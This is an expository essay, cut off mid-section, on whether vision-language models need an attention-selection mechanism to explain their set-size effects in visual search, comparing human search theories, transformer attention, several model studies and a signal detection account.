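# Visual search in vision-language models: is an attention-selection mechanism needed to explain it?

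## Visual search, set-size effects and what counts as a selection mechanism

Visual search is the task of finding a particular object, the target, among other objects in a picture, the distractors. Psychologists have used it for decades to study attention, by varying the number of distractors and measuring how much longer people take or how many more mistakes they make. Since at least 2024, researchers have given the same task to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The models often have trouble with the displays that slow people down. The standard explanation of the human pattern is that people have an attention mechanism that selects a few objects at a time for closer processing. It is much less clear whether the models need such a mechanism, or what it would mean for them to have one.

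Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, showed several models a red T among red Ls and black Ts on a white field and asked whether the picture contained a red T. Neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, because the Ls are also red and the other Ts are black. When the number of letters rises from 4 to 32, a person still answers correctly nearly every time, but more slowly. A model that has to answer in one word may start to miss the target, and a model that writes out its reasoning first may write more of it. If the red Ls are replaced with black Ts, the target is the only red letter, and adding more letters has almost no effect on the person or the model.

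The set size is the number of items in the display, including the target, and the set-size effect is the drop in accuracy or increase in search time as items are added. The all-black version is a feature search, because the target differs from everything else in one feature. When accuracy and search time hardly change with set size, psychologists say that the target pops out. The version with red Ls is a conjunction search, because only the combination of red and T identifies the target. Some papers on models, such as *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), call the two tasks "disjunctive" and "conjunctive". According to *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), search is attractive for testing models because an experimenter can vary set size, features and target presence systematically and learn something about a system whose internals are opaque. How much the experimenter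 learns is debatable, because the same pattern of results in people turned out to fit more than one mechanism.

### Search slopes

Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz (2009) note in *Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search* that response time grows roughly linearly with set size when people can look for as long as they like and eye movements are not the limiting factor. The slope of that line, in milliseconds per item, is called the search slope. It is more informative than the raw response time because the time to read the display and press a key goes into the intercept. Slopes are near zero when the target pops out. For a T among Ls of the same colour, Wolfe (2023) in *Visual Search* puts the slope at 20 to 40 ms per item when the target is present and a bit more than twice that when it is absent.

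The doubling has a simple explanation if people check items one at a time. Say each check takes $t$ milliseconds, the order is random, and the search stops as soon as the target turns up. With $n$ items, a person has to check all of them before answering "no", but on average only $(n+1)/2$ of them before hitting the target:

$$RT_{absent} = a + t\,n, \qquad RT_{present} = a + t\,\frac{n+1}{2}$$

so the slope is $t$ in the first case and $t/2$ in the second.

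Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, found a pattern close to this. In the conjunction condition, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. In the feature condition, the distractors were the same, but the target was any blue letter or any S. The table gives the slopes for both conditions and two later sets of slopes, one for a digital "2" among digital "5"s from *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) and one from the human conjunction data that Wick uses as a benchmark. The ratio is the target-absent slope divided by the target-present slope.

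| Search | Present, ms per item | Absent, ms per item | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S among brown Ts and green Xs | 3.1 | 25.1 | 8.1 | Treisman and Gelade |
| Green T among brown Ts and green Xs | 28.7 | 67.1 | 2.3 | Treisman and Gelade |
| Red O among green Os and red Ns (easy to tell apart) | 20.5 | 39.5 | 1.9 | Treisman and Gelade |
| Green T among blue Ts and green Xs (similar inks) | 55.1 | 92.4 | 1.7 | Treisman and Gelade |
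| Digital 2 among digital 5s | 43 | 95 | 2.2 | Wolfe |
| Human conjunction benchmark | 9.2 | 25.7 | 2.8 | Wick |

So "about twice" is a fair rule for inefficient searches, with a good deal of scatter. The last row probably doesn't measure people looking for a red T among letters. Its data come from Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz's group, and *What are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?* (Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2011) describes the group's conjunction task as combining colour with orientation.

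More seriously, the rule does not establish that items are checked one at a time. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions the alternative in passing: models in which all items are processed in parallel but share a limited capacity. Suppose a fixed total rate of processing is split among the unfinished items, and when an item finishes, its share goes to the rest. If finishing times are exponentially distributed, items finish at a steady overall rate, all $n$ must finish before a "no", and on average $(n+1)/2$ finish by the time the target does. This gives the two equations above without a serial scan.

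### Feature-integration theory and Guided Search

Treisman and Gelade's own explanation relied on serial attention. In feature-integration theory, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and in parallel across the whole visual field, but it registers each dimension separately. To know that a particular red and a particular T shape belong together, a person has to focus attention on the place where both occur. Attention is the "glue" that joins the features, and it can go to only one place at a time. Without it, features may recombine at random, and someone looking at red Ls and black Ts could report a red T that is not there. Treisman and Gelade called this an illusory conjunction; the more general name is a binding error.

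Treisman and Gelade had evidence beyond the slopes. With a single letter on the card, people took 422 ms to respond to the conjunction target, no longer than for the feature targets (426 ms for shape, 446 ms for colour), so green Ts were not in themselves hard to recognise. Responses to them were slower only when the card also held items they could be confused with. When the items were harder to tell apart, the slope was nearly three times steeper, but search time still rose linearly with set size. In a search for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones, where a single feature defines the target, people were slower than in the conjunction search, yet their search time did not rise linearly with set size. They concluded that a search can be slow without being an item-by-item check, which also matters when interpreting a model's poor performance on a crowded picture.

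However, the theory was too strict. During the 1980s, several groups found conjunction searches that were much faster than a scan of every item would allow. Wolfe's example in *Guided Search 6.0* is a search for a 2 among 5s where the 2 is known to be purple and half the items are purple. People can ignore the other half, which halves the slope. Similarly, people searching for the red T have no reason to inspect black letters.

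Wolfe's Guided Search, first published with two colleagues in 1989 and revised several times since, keeps the selection stage and adds a "priority map" to guide it. Selection is needed because object recognition can handle only one or a very few items at a time. The map ranks locations by how promising they are, and attention goes to the highest peak. If the item there is a distractor, attention moves on until the target is found or a quitting signal reaches its threshold. In the 2021 version, the map combines five sources: salience in the picture, the features of the target, recent search history, reward, and the layout and meaning of the scene. Attention selects about 20 items per second, but recognising one takes more than 150 ms, so at least three must be in progress at once, which makes the model a hybrid of serial and parallel processing.

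Wolfe defines selective attention as the processes that determine which items or regions pass through the bottleneck. Because this definition is functional, one can ask whether anything in a vision-language model performs that function without expecting it to resemble a part of the brain. The encyclopedia entry *Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2025) still lists whether human search is mainly serial, parallel or both as an open question.

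### From picture to answer in a vision-language model

Designs differ, and companies do not disclose every detail of their commercial models, but the usual route from the picture of letters to the word "yes" is this:

1. Software scales the image to a size that the model accepts and cuts it into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide.
2. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In most current models the encoder is itself a stack of transformer layers, in which the vectors exchange information, so the vector for a patch with the stem of a T also comes to reflect what is around it.
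3. A small network converts these vectors into the format of the language model. The results are the visual tokens. Some models merge neighbouring patches on the way to keep the sequence short.
4. The language model takes the visual tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence and passes them through its own transformer layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately.
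5. From the vector at the last position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token comes out and joins the end of the sequence, and the model runs again to produce the next.

Visual tokens correspond to patches of the image, not to individual letters. A T may be split across two patches, and one patch may contain parts of both a T and an L. The number of visual tokens also does not depend on the number of letters. A 448 × 448 pixel image divided into 14-pixel patches has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches whether it shows 4 letters or 32.

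The attention heads in steps 2 and 4 all compute the same formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Learned parameters give every token a query, a key and a value vector, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. For token $i$, the head scores how well its query matches the key of each available token $j$ by taking the dot product of the two vectors. It divides this by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, to keep the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns the resulting scores $s_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to one, $w_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. The output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors with these weights, so the content of the tokens determines how much each one contributes.

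A transformer's attention head can select strongly or hardly at all. Suppose that $n$ visual tokens each carry one letter, that blank patches score too low to matter, and that the target's score is 3 higher than each distractor's. The target's weight is then $e^3/(e^3+n-1)$, which is 0.87 for 4 letters and 0.39 for 32. With a lead of about 5.3, the weight would still be 0.87 at 32 letters. So a head can come close to picking a single item, and a head with a smaller lead shows a set-size effect even though it never checks items one after another. The shared name "attention" doesn't show that a head selects items as human visual attention does, and Zhang and colleagues caution against equating the two.

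In most language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens. If the picture precedes the question, the words "red T" therefore cannot influence the visual tokens, and any selection of the target has to happen where later tokens draw information from the picture. In Guided Search, by contrast, knowledge of the target shapes the priority map from the start.

A single forward pass, one run through all the layers, has no reaction time in the psychologist's sense, because for an image of a given size and a given question, the model carries out the same sequence of operations with 4 letters as with 32. Timing the pass would mostly measure the hardware. If extra letters make the search harder in one pass, the effect has to show up in the answer, so many studies measure accuracy. Wick instead counts reasoning tokens, the text that some models write for themselves before they answer. Each token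 takes another forward pass, so their number can grow with difficulty, and the search slope becomes tokens per item. Wick calls the analogy to reaction time imperfect, since training shapes how much a model writes. A count that stays flat as items are added may mean that the search was easy, or that the model wrote almost nothing for any display. People in the human benchmark could look until they answered and were right about 98% of the time, so nearly all of their set-size effect is in reaction time rather than accuracy.

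### Three claims about selection

The claim that the model needs selection can mean that it needs a selection module, a separate component that chooses which part of the image to process further. For example, Wolfe and Horowitz (2004), in *What attributes guide the deployment of visual attention*, conceive of guidance in human search as a control module. The five steps above include no such module. Engineers can add one, such as a routine that crops and enlarges a promising region, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately left such routines out of their tests. Error rates still rose with set size in conjunction search, so an added module did not produce the effect.

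A weaker claim is that the model has learned selection, meaning that ordinary parts of the trained network select even though nobody built them to. A candidate under Wolfe's definition would be an attention head that gives high weight to visual tokens on red Ts when the question asks for a red T, and to other tokens when the question changes. The model's design does not show whether training has produced such heads, so one has to examine the trained network. A high weight alone is weak evidence, because the information the head collects from those tokens may not affect the answer.

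The model may instead process all items alike and be limited by other factors. More items give more chances for a noisy false match, small letters lose detail in the image patches, and objects that share features interfere with one another. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* explains conjunction costs through interference and presents serial search as one way to reduce it. Selection would then be a remedy for the set-size effect, whereas the usual inference treats it as the cause. A model could therefore have heads that select items and still lose accuracy for an unrelated reason, such as blurred letters.

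The word "need" is also ambiguous. If selection is needed to explain the behaviour, accounts without it should fail to predict the data. If the model causally uses selection, switching it off should impair search. If selection is a useful addition, adding it should improve accuracy. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A crop routine might help only because it enlarges the letters, which would be little evidence of how the model searches without it. An attention head could be necessary for finding the red T at every set size, including 4 letters. It would then be part of how the model searches but would not explain why 32 letters are harder.

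## How vision-language models perform on search displays

Before asking whether selection explains the set-size effect in vision-language models, one has to know how large the effect is, which displays it appears on, and what kinds of mistakes the models make. The cleanest evidence comes from models that answer immediately, with a grid cell or a yes or no, because written reasoning adds a further process to the forward pass. The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would do, so the differences between displays matter more here than the absolute scores.

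### Finding a circle or a digit

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, a study by a group at Cambridge, the target was always present and the model had to name the quadrant of the image that contained it, so guessing gives 25%. The main models were GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Llama 3.2 90B (2024). Ninety people, thirty for each of three tasks, worked through a sample of the same displays, seeing each for only 1.5 seconds, or 3 seconds in the digit task. Because of the time limit, the effect of set size appears in people's accuracy, as it does in the models'. The limit also makes the human level of accuracy somewhat arbitrary, since a longer look would have raised it. It is therefore safer to compare how the conditions rank by accuracy than to compare percentages such as 85% and 98%.

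The circle task was to find one larger circle among up to 49 others. When the larger circle's radius was 30 pixels, GPT-4o found it 83% of the time, however many circles there were. At 25 pixels its accuracy was 72% and fell slightly as the number of circles increased, and at 22.5 pixels it was 43% and fell more steeply. People's accuracy also dropped as the target got smaller, from 96% to 88% to 59%. How strongly a larger circle pops out therefore depends on the size difference, for GPT-4o as for people. Claude's accuracy fell with the number of circles at all three target sizes, and Llama did poorly throughout.

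In the digit task, the target is a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. The two digits are mirror images built from the same strokes, and the researchers rotated each one at random. In one kind of display the target had a unique colour, and in another all digits had the same colour. In the third, only the combination of colour and shape identified the target, for instance a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s. The researchers also call the single-colour display a conjunction search, because the target is a particular arrangement of line segments, but it is closer to finding a T among Ls of the same colour than to finding the red T. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the models, the lower two rows show the average hit rate across the four quadrants, which contained the target about equally often.

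| Display | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in a colour of its own | 98 | 85 | 68 | 55 |
| All digits in one colour | 64 | 56 | 59 | 42 |
| Only colour and shape together identify the target | 69 | 41 | 37 | 31 |

The researchers measured the set-size effect as the correlation $r$ between the number of distractors and whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o it was 0.017 in the colour search, −0.267 in the single-colour search and −0.244 in the search for a combination. The last two look deceptively small, because a single answer can only be right or wrong and most of its variation is noise. With an overall accuracy $p$ and a standard deviation $s_n$ for the number of distractors, the slope of the best-fitting line is

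$$b = r\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s_n}$$

If the numbers of distractors were spread evenly from 0 to 99, $s_n$ is about 29. On that assumption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell across the range by about 46 percentage points in the single-colour search and 41 in the combination search, but did not fall in the colour search. Claude's fell by about 10 points in the colour search, 27 in the single-colour search and 36 in the combination search. Distractors therefore affected Claude least in the colour search, but its accuracy still dropped, so this was not a clean case of pop-out.

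GPT-4o's accuracy in the colour search stayed at 85% whether the display held a handful of digits or a hundred, so its errors probably have little to do with search. Some may come from targets near the border between quadrants. The researchers removed displays with such targets from the human sample, but the models had to answer those as well. With uniform placement, more than a quarter of targets would fall in the excluded border strips, and some of those are hard to assign to a quadrant even for someone who has found them.

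In the colour search, people read an instruction such as "Find the red 2", whereas the prompt for the models named only the digit. GPT-4o therefore produced its flat line without being told which colour to look for. This is some evidence that the advantage of an odd colour arises in how the model encodes the picture, though it is not conclusive, since later layers could still compare the items with one another.

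A flat accuracy curve is weak evidence of efficient search unless accuracy is high. Llama 3.2 11B, a smaller model, also showed no set-size effect in the colour search ($r$ = 0.015), but it was right only about 35% of the time, so its accuracy had hardly any room to fall. In the two harder searches, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 90B fell by only about 16 or 17 points over the range of set sizes, but for the same reason these shallow slopes do not show that it searched more efficiently than GPT-4o.

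The third task used discs shaded to look like spheres lit from one side, with the target lit from the opposite direction to the rest. People found targets lit from below more often (91%) than targets lit from above (81%), and did worse when the light came from the left or right. GPT-4o also found targets lit from below more often (73%) than targets lit from above (55%). The researchers suggest that it learned from photographs that light mostly comes from above. If so, the same targets can be easier for a model and for people because the model learned from scenes like those people see, regardless of how it searches.

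### Training on search displays

People get better at such searches with practice, so the Cambridge group fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on examples of this one task. The examples were single-colour digit displays labelled with the correct quadrant. Averaged over the quadrants, the hit rate rose from 57% before training to 67% after 10 examples, 80% after 100 and 83% after 1,000. Performance also improved on displays with 50 to 99 distractors, although the training displays contained at most 49. Fine-tuning reduced the set-size effect but did not eliminate it.

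Part of this gain came from the model no longer favouring one quadrant, which raises its score even if it finds the digit no more often. Before training, GPT-4o chose the top-left quadrant in 8% of trials and the bottom-right in 35%, and 4% of its answers named no valid quadrant. After training on 1,000 examples, it chose each quadrant in 22% to 28% of trials and gave no invalid answers.

The transfer tests make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. The researchers also tested the fine-tuned models on a single-colour search for a T among Ls, where they improved mildly, and on a search for digits defined by both colour and shape, where they did not improve. Both tests asked for a quadrant, so better answering habits should have helped in both, as should a general search routine. Training probably made the models better at telling stroke arrangements apart, which the T search also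 requires, but no better at combining colour with shape.

### Saying whether the target is there

Zhang and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, asked models whether a picture contained a solid yellow square. They built nine conditions. In six, the target differed from everything else in colour, shape or material, for example because all the other items were blue or because all the other squares had a speckled texture. In the remaining three, only a combination of features identified it. Displays held 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 items, and half contained the target. Each condition also had a three-dimensional version, in which a cube replaced the square and objects could cast shadows and partly hide one another. With 25 random layouts of every configuration, there were 6,300 images.

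The group showed samples of these images to 1,250 people online and the full set to three lightweight Google models, accessed in August 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3 27B. The models had to output a single 0 or 1. Because they otherwise give the same answer every time, the group asked about each image ten times, adding between one and ten full stops to the prompt to get some variation.

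When the target had a unique colour, the models' average error rate stayed below 5% for displays of up to 256 items. Unique shapes were also easy, with somewhat more errors in large three-dimensional displays. The speckled texture was much harder. In the two conjunction conditions with three types of distractor, error rates reached 40 to 50% at large set sizes (chance is 50%). *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* had already reported worse performance on conjunction searches. The Delft study extends this finding to much larger displays and compares the models directly with people.

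### The correlations between people and models

Zhang and colleagues ranked the 18 combinations of condition and dimensionality by difficulty. Model error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human error rates and 0.91 with human response times. Displays that are hard for people are therefore mostly hard for the models, but these correlations are much weaker evidence that models and people search in the same way.

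One problem is that the researchers designed the conditions to run from "easy" to "very hard", so almost any system that has more trouble telling similar objects apart than dissimilar ones will roughly reproduce that order. Zhang and colleagues themselves say the agreement might come from image properties that would constrain any observer. The 18 cells are also nine conditions counted twice, once flat and once in depth, and each model value is an average over three models from one company.

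A rank correlation also barely registers the kind of disagreement that would separate two mechanisms. Without ties, its formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$ and $n$ is the number of cells. Suppose that people and models agree perfectly except that two neighbouring conditions change places. The sum is then 2, and with $n = 18$ the correlation drops from 1 to 0.998. Yet one such reversal may be the most informative result in the study.

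Finally, each cell pools all set sizes and both target-present and target-absent trials. This removes the search slopes and the difference between misses and false alarms. Much of the disagreement between people and models is in those two measures.

### Where people and models disagree

In most of the Delft conditions, people were slower when the target was absent but made fewer errors, because they kept looking before they said no. The models instead tended to favour one answer in hard displays. In the plain conjunction search, with yellow circles and blue squares as distractors, they favoured "present", making at most 9% errors when the yellow square was there and more than 50% at the largest set size when it was not. In the texture search they favoured "absent". They almost never reported a target that wasn't there, but missed about half of the targets at 256 items. The bias was strongest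 in the three-dimensional conjunction of colour, shape and material, with up to 79% misses and almost no false reports. A model that says "absent" to nearly everything can therefore have an average error of 40%.

People took longer over difficult pictures, which a model cannot do in a single forward pass. That limit does not explain why the models said "present" to some displays and "absent" to others. Which answer they leaned towards seems to depend on the distractors. They leaned towards "present" when yellow and square appeared on different objects, and towards "absent" when the distractors included textured yellow squares. A binding error would produce the false "present" answers. When the models wrongly answered "absent", they may have failed to see that one square lacked the texture. Zhang and colleagues note that Wick found a similar reversal between present and absent trials in models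 that write out their reasoning, so the reversal may not be limited to immediate answers.

People and the models differed on which of two conjunction searches was harder. Both displays had 128 items, including a target yellow square. The first also contained 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares, while the second contained 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles. People found the second display easier, although it is more varied. Zhang and colleagues explain this by proposing that people ignore everything blue, which leaves 43 yellow items to check in the second display instead of 65 in the first. The models did worse on the second display. This is odd if only the resemblance between target and distractors matters, because the blue circles share neither colour nor shape with the target and replaced items that shared one or the other.

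The digit task gave a similar result with different models. When some of the digits had the wrong colour and could be ignored, people's scores rose from 64% to 69%, whereas all three models' scores fell by at least ten points. However, the wording of the question in the digit task changed along with the display. In the Delft study, the models tended to answer "present" in the condition with blue circles, so the extra errors may reflect a greater readiness to say yes rather than a failure to filter. Still, two research groups found that being able to narrow the search helped people but not the models.

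Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because a model cannot filter the display and then re-examine what is left in a single forward pass. This goes too far, because a forward pass runs through dozens of layers, and the design allows an early layer to mark yellow items and a later one to check their shapes. The behaviour suggests only that these models gained nothing from such a procedure.

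The contrast between people and models is weaker for target position. People did best with targets near the centre of the screen and had more trouble on the left, while model errors in the Delft study hardly depended on where the target was. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers compared images within groups of 25 target-present images that shared a condition, set size and dimensionality. For the models, 71 of the 126 groups contained no misses and so could not show an effect of position. The evidence that position hardly mattered therefore comes from the other 55 groups.

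In the quadrant task, accuracy depended heavily on the target's position. When the target had a unique colour, Claude found 94% of targets in the bottom-left quadrant but only 26% of those in the top-left. Its "top left" answers were right 96% of the time, so it seems to have avoided that answer rather than confused the locations. GPT-4o favoured the top right, especially when the target was defined by a combination of features, where it gave that answer in 48% of trials. These preferences changed from task to task, and fine-tuning nearly removed GPT-4o's. They look more like default answers than poor vision in particular quadrants, similar to a bias toward "present" or "absent" in a task with two answers.

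### Naming what is odd

Pop-out has so far looked fairly robust for colour and for large differences in size, but *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often miss differences that people notice at once. Its benchmark, SalBench, has 2,514 artificial arrays of 7 × 7 items and 2,001 photographs, each with one object that stands out. The model has to name the feature in which the object differs, but does not have to locate the object. It chooses from colour, orientation and size for the arrays, and from seven features for the photographs, where several may apply. The F1 score combines the share of the model's named features that were correct with the share of the correct features that it named.

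GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the arrays and 47.6 on the photographs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.7 and 48.2, and Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model from 2024, scored 88.8 and 41.6. On the arrays, GPT-4o almost always named a clear colour difference, but it named only 66% of differences between very similar colours. It named size correctly in 93% of arrays when the odd item had less than 0.3 times or more than 3 times the area of the others. This fell to 59% when the size difference was moderate and 37% when it was small. People were also less accurate with small size differences in the circle task, so those differences may not be obvious to them either. The results for moderate differences are therefore better evidence that a difference in a basic feature does not automatically stand out to a model.

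When the odd item differed in orientation, GPT-4o said so in at least 96% of cases, and it did no worse when the rotation was less than 30 degrees. But its F1 for orientation was only 86.3, which implies that about a fifth of its "orientation" answers were wrong. GPT-4o may also have answered "orientation" by default when it could not tell, which would make small rotations look easier than they were.

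In two further versions of the SalBench task, Dahou and colleagues gave the model the location of the odd object, either as coordinates in the prompt or as a red box in the picture. If finding the object were the main obstacle, this should have helped. On photographs, GPT-4o's score went from 47.6 to 47.3 with coordinates and 42.6 with the box, while Claude's rose from 48.2 to 51.1 and 53.9. Both cues are imperfect, since a model has to match coordinates to a place in the image, and a red box adds another odd feature. Even so, most of the errors on photographs remained when the model was given the location, and they seem to come from comparing objects and describing the difference.

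The number of distractors mattered for some features and not for others. GPT-4o's score for colour was 88.2 on photographs with fewer than 7 distractors and 89.8 on those with more than 25, while its score for pattern fell from 57.0 to 29.4. The comparison is looser than in the other two studies because these were different photographs rather than the same scene with more objects added, but the stable colour score agrees with both.

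Dahou and colleagues also built new models from existing language models and vision encoders, and included a million artificial odd-one-out images in the training. These models still scored about 16 to 19 on naming the feature in the arrays. A model that always gave the same one of three equally common answers would score about 17, so the new models had learned almost nothing useful for the test. Dahou and colleagues conclude that current architectures and training methods are unsuited to the task. I doubt the claim about architectures, because a hundred examples improved GPT-4o's performance on the quadrant task, and poor training would also explain the new models' failure.

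### The facts to explain

An account of visual search in these models, with or without selection, has to cover the following:

1. Search for a unique colour can stay accurate up to 256 items, so the mere number of objects is not what limits the models.
2. Accuracy falls steeply, by more than 40 points for GPT-4o, when the target shares its features with the distractors.
3. Whether a target pops out depends on how large the difference is as well as on the feature. A slightly larger circle is subject to a set-size effect and a much larger one is not.
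4. Distractors that people can dismiss by colour do not make the search easier for the models, and may make it harder.
5. Hard displays produce default answers, whose direction varies with the model, the question and the kind of distractor.
6. Training on single-colour digits improves search in larger displays and carries over to Ts and Ls, but not to combinations of colour and shape.
7. Pointing out the odd object leaves most errors on photographs in place, so some failures that look like failures of search occur after the object has been found.

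The colour result has the broadest support, from several models and all three studies. The fourth and fifth facts show the clearest differences between models and people, but the fourth is based on two imperfect comparisons, and the fifth could result largely from how a model turns uncertain evidence into an answer.

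## Set-size effects from noise and the decision rule

Adding letters to a display can lower accuracy even if the observer, human or machine, registers every letter as well as before. Each extra red L or black T is another item that could be mistaken for a red T. If the observer's impression of each letter is slightly noisy, some displays will contain an L that looks more like a red T than the real one does. This produces a set-size effect even in an observer with no selection stage and no limit on how many items it can process at once. Signal detection theory, the standard theory of how people detect faint signals, predicts the size of this effect.

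### The maximum rule

Suppose the observer measures how much each item resembles the target, and noise makes this measurement vary from one presentation to the next. For distractors, the measurements are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the target, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), so $d'$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations of the noise. In the simplest version of the theory, $d'$ doesn't depend on the number of items, which psychologists call unlimited capacity.

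The observer then applies the maximum rule: take the largest response in the display and answer "present" if it exceeds a criterion $c$. In a display of $N$ distractors, each response stays below $c$ with probability $\Phi(c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The observer correctly answers "absent" only if all $N$ stay below. When the target is there, it stays below $c$ with probability $\Phi(c-d')$, and the observer misses it only if the other $N-1$ items stay below as well. The false-alarm rate $F$ and the hit rate $H$ are therefore

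$$F = 1-\Phi(c)^N, \qquad H = 1-\Phi(c-d')\,\Phi(c)^{N-1}$$

If half the displays contain a target, accuracy is $(H+1-F)/2$. The table gives the results, in percent, for an observer who uses the best criterion for each set size.

| Items | Best $c$ at $d'=2$ | Hits at $d'=2$ | False alarms at $d'=2$ | Accuracy at $d'=2$ | Accuracy at $d'=4$ | Accuracy at $d'=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84 | 16 | 84 | 98 | 99.9 |
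| 4 | 1.55 | 73 | 22 | 75 | 96 | 99.7 |
| 16 | 2.05 | 62 | 28 | 67 | 93 | 99.5 |
| 64 | 2.50 | 53 | 33 | 60 | 89 | 99.1 |

At $d'=2$ the observer goes from fairly reliable to not much better than chance as set size grows, although it processes each item exactly as well among 64 as on its own. At $d'=6$ the accuracy curve is so flat that experimenters would call it pop-out. The two observers differ only in how far apart the target and the distractors are.

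Verghese (2001), in *Visual Search and Attention*, illustrates the same point with a target line tilted by 45 degrees. Among vertical lines, the maximum rule picks the display with the target 99.8% of the time when there are 8 lines and 99.6% when there are 32. Among lines with nearly the same tilt as the target, the figures are 77.8% and 68.0%. She concludes that search difficulty lies on a continuum rather than dividing into two kinds of search. GPT-4o's results in the circle task fit this description. Verghese also notes that the maximum rule is close to optimal if the responses to different items are independent, so the set-size effect does not come from a poor decision rule.

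Serial accounts of search usually assume that an observer who checks a distractor never mistakes it for a target, so errors come only from items the observer did not get to. Palmer, Verghese and Pavel (2000), in *The psychophysics of visual search*, call this a high-threshold theory and compare it with signal detection theory on the effects of set size, similarity, number of targets, response bias, added noise and variety among the distractors. Almost all the results contradicted the high-threshold theory and agreed with signal detection theory. They conclude that simple searches can be explained without a capacity limit or serial processing.

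### Where the criterion sits

When a model must answer yes or no, the criterion $c$ can matter as much as $d'$. The table assumes an observer who raises $c$ as the display grows. With 16 items, an observer with $d'=2$ who kept $c$ at 1, the best value for a single item, would report a target in 99% of the displays that had one, but also in 94% of those that did not. The vision-language models behaved rather like this in the Delft study's plain conjunction search, where they seldom missed the yellow square but often reported one that was not there.

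The texture search in the same study is harder to explain this way. The models missed about half the targets among 256 items and rarely gave a false report. With $c$ and $d'$ fixed, extra items can only raise the hit rate, because a distractor sometimes crosses the criterion when the target does not. So if the models missed fewer targets in small displays, either their criterion rose or $d'$ fell as set size increased.

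The quadrant task needs no criterion because the observer can simply name the quadrant with the largest response, so we can check a constant $d'$ against GPT-4o's results. We again assume that the number of distractors was spread evenly from 0 to 99. In the single-colour digit search, a $d'$ of about 1.9 reproduces GPT-4o's average accuracy of 56% and predicts that the best-fitting line falls by about 33 percentage points over that range. The fall estimated from GPT-4o's answers was 46 points. In the search for a combination of colour and shape, a $d'$ of about 1.1 reproduces the average accuracy of 41% and predicts a fall of about 29 points, compared with an estimated fall of 41.

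By this rough calculation, noise and the maximum rule would account for about 70% of the set-size effect in both searches. The rest may arise because $d'$ falls as items are added to the display. It could also arise because GPT-4o defaulted to one quadrant in hard displays without using all the evidence it had.

### Conjunctions

The theory extends to conjunction search without adding a stage that binds features together. Eckstein, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *A signal detection model predicts the effects of set size*, assume that each item gives one noisy response for each relevant feature and that the observer adds them up. Take the red T again, with a distance of $d'$ between red and black and the same distance between T and L. A red L matches the target in colour, so only the shape response separates the two, and it does so by $d'$. But the sum contains the noise of both responses,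 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The same holds for a black T. In general, if a distractor differs from the target in $r$ of the $f$ relevant features, then

$$d'_{\text{effective}} = \frac{r\,d'}{\sqrt{f}}$$

which gives $d'/\sqrt{2}$ for an ordinary conjunction. The loss looks modest but has a large effect in crowded displays. Eckstein and colleagues tabulate accuracy for an observer who has to say which of two displays contains the target. With $d'=3$ in a feature search, accuracy falls from 98% with one item per display to 86% with 31. In the matching conjunction search $d'$ is 2.12, and accuracy falls from 93% to about 71%. The conjunction is harder and has the steeper slope, although the observer processes all items in parallel in both cases.

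People search more efficiently for a target defined by three features, when each distractor shares only one of them with it, than for an ordinary conjunction. This result helped motivate Guided Search, but the formula also accounts for it without any guidance. For the three-feature target, $r$ is 2 and $f$ is 3, so the effective distance is $1.15\,d'$, compared with $0.71\,d'$ for an ordinary conjunction.

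The same reasoning gives grounds to doubt Zhang and colleagues' view that people in the Delft study found the display with blue circles easier because they ignored everything blue. A blue circle differs from the target, a yellow square, in both features, so its effective distance is twice that of a yellow circle or a blue square. The 42 blue circles would therefore hardly ever produce the largest response, and the display of 128 items would be about as hard as one of 86. Even an observer who filters nothing should find the display with blue circles easier. The human result is then weak evidence of filtering, and the noise account has only the models' opposite result left to explain.

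### Tests on people

Eckstein (1998) designed an experiment to separate the noise account from serial attention. Each display showed twelve ellipses in a circle, all equally far from the point of gaze. In the conjunction search, the target was a tilted, high-contrast ellipse among upright high-contrast ellipses and tilted low-contrast ones. Two displays appeared one after the other for a tenth of a second each, too briefly for eye movements, and the observer had to say which one contained the target. Eckstein varied the set size by drawing black boxes around the 4, 6 or 12 relevant ellipses, so the spacing between items stayed the same.

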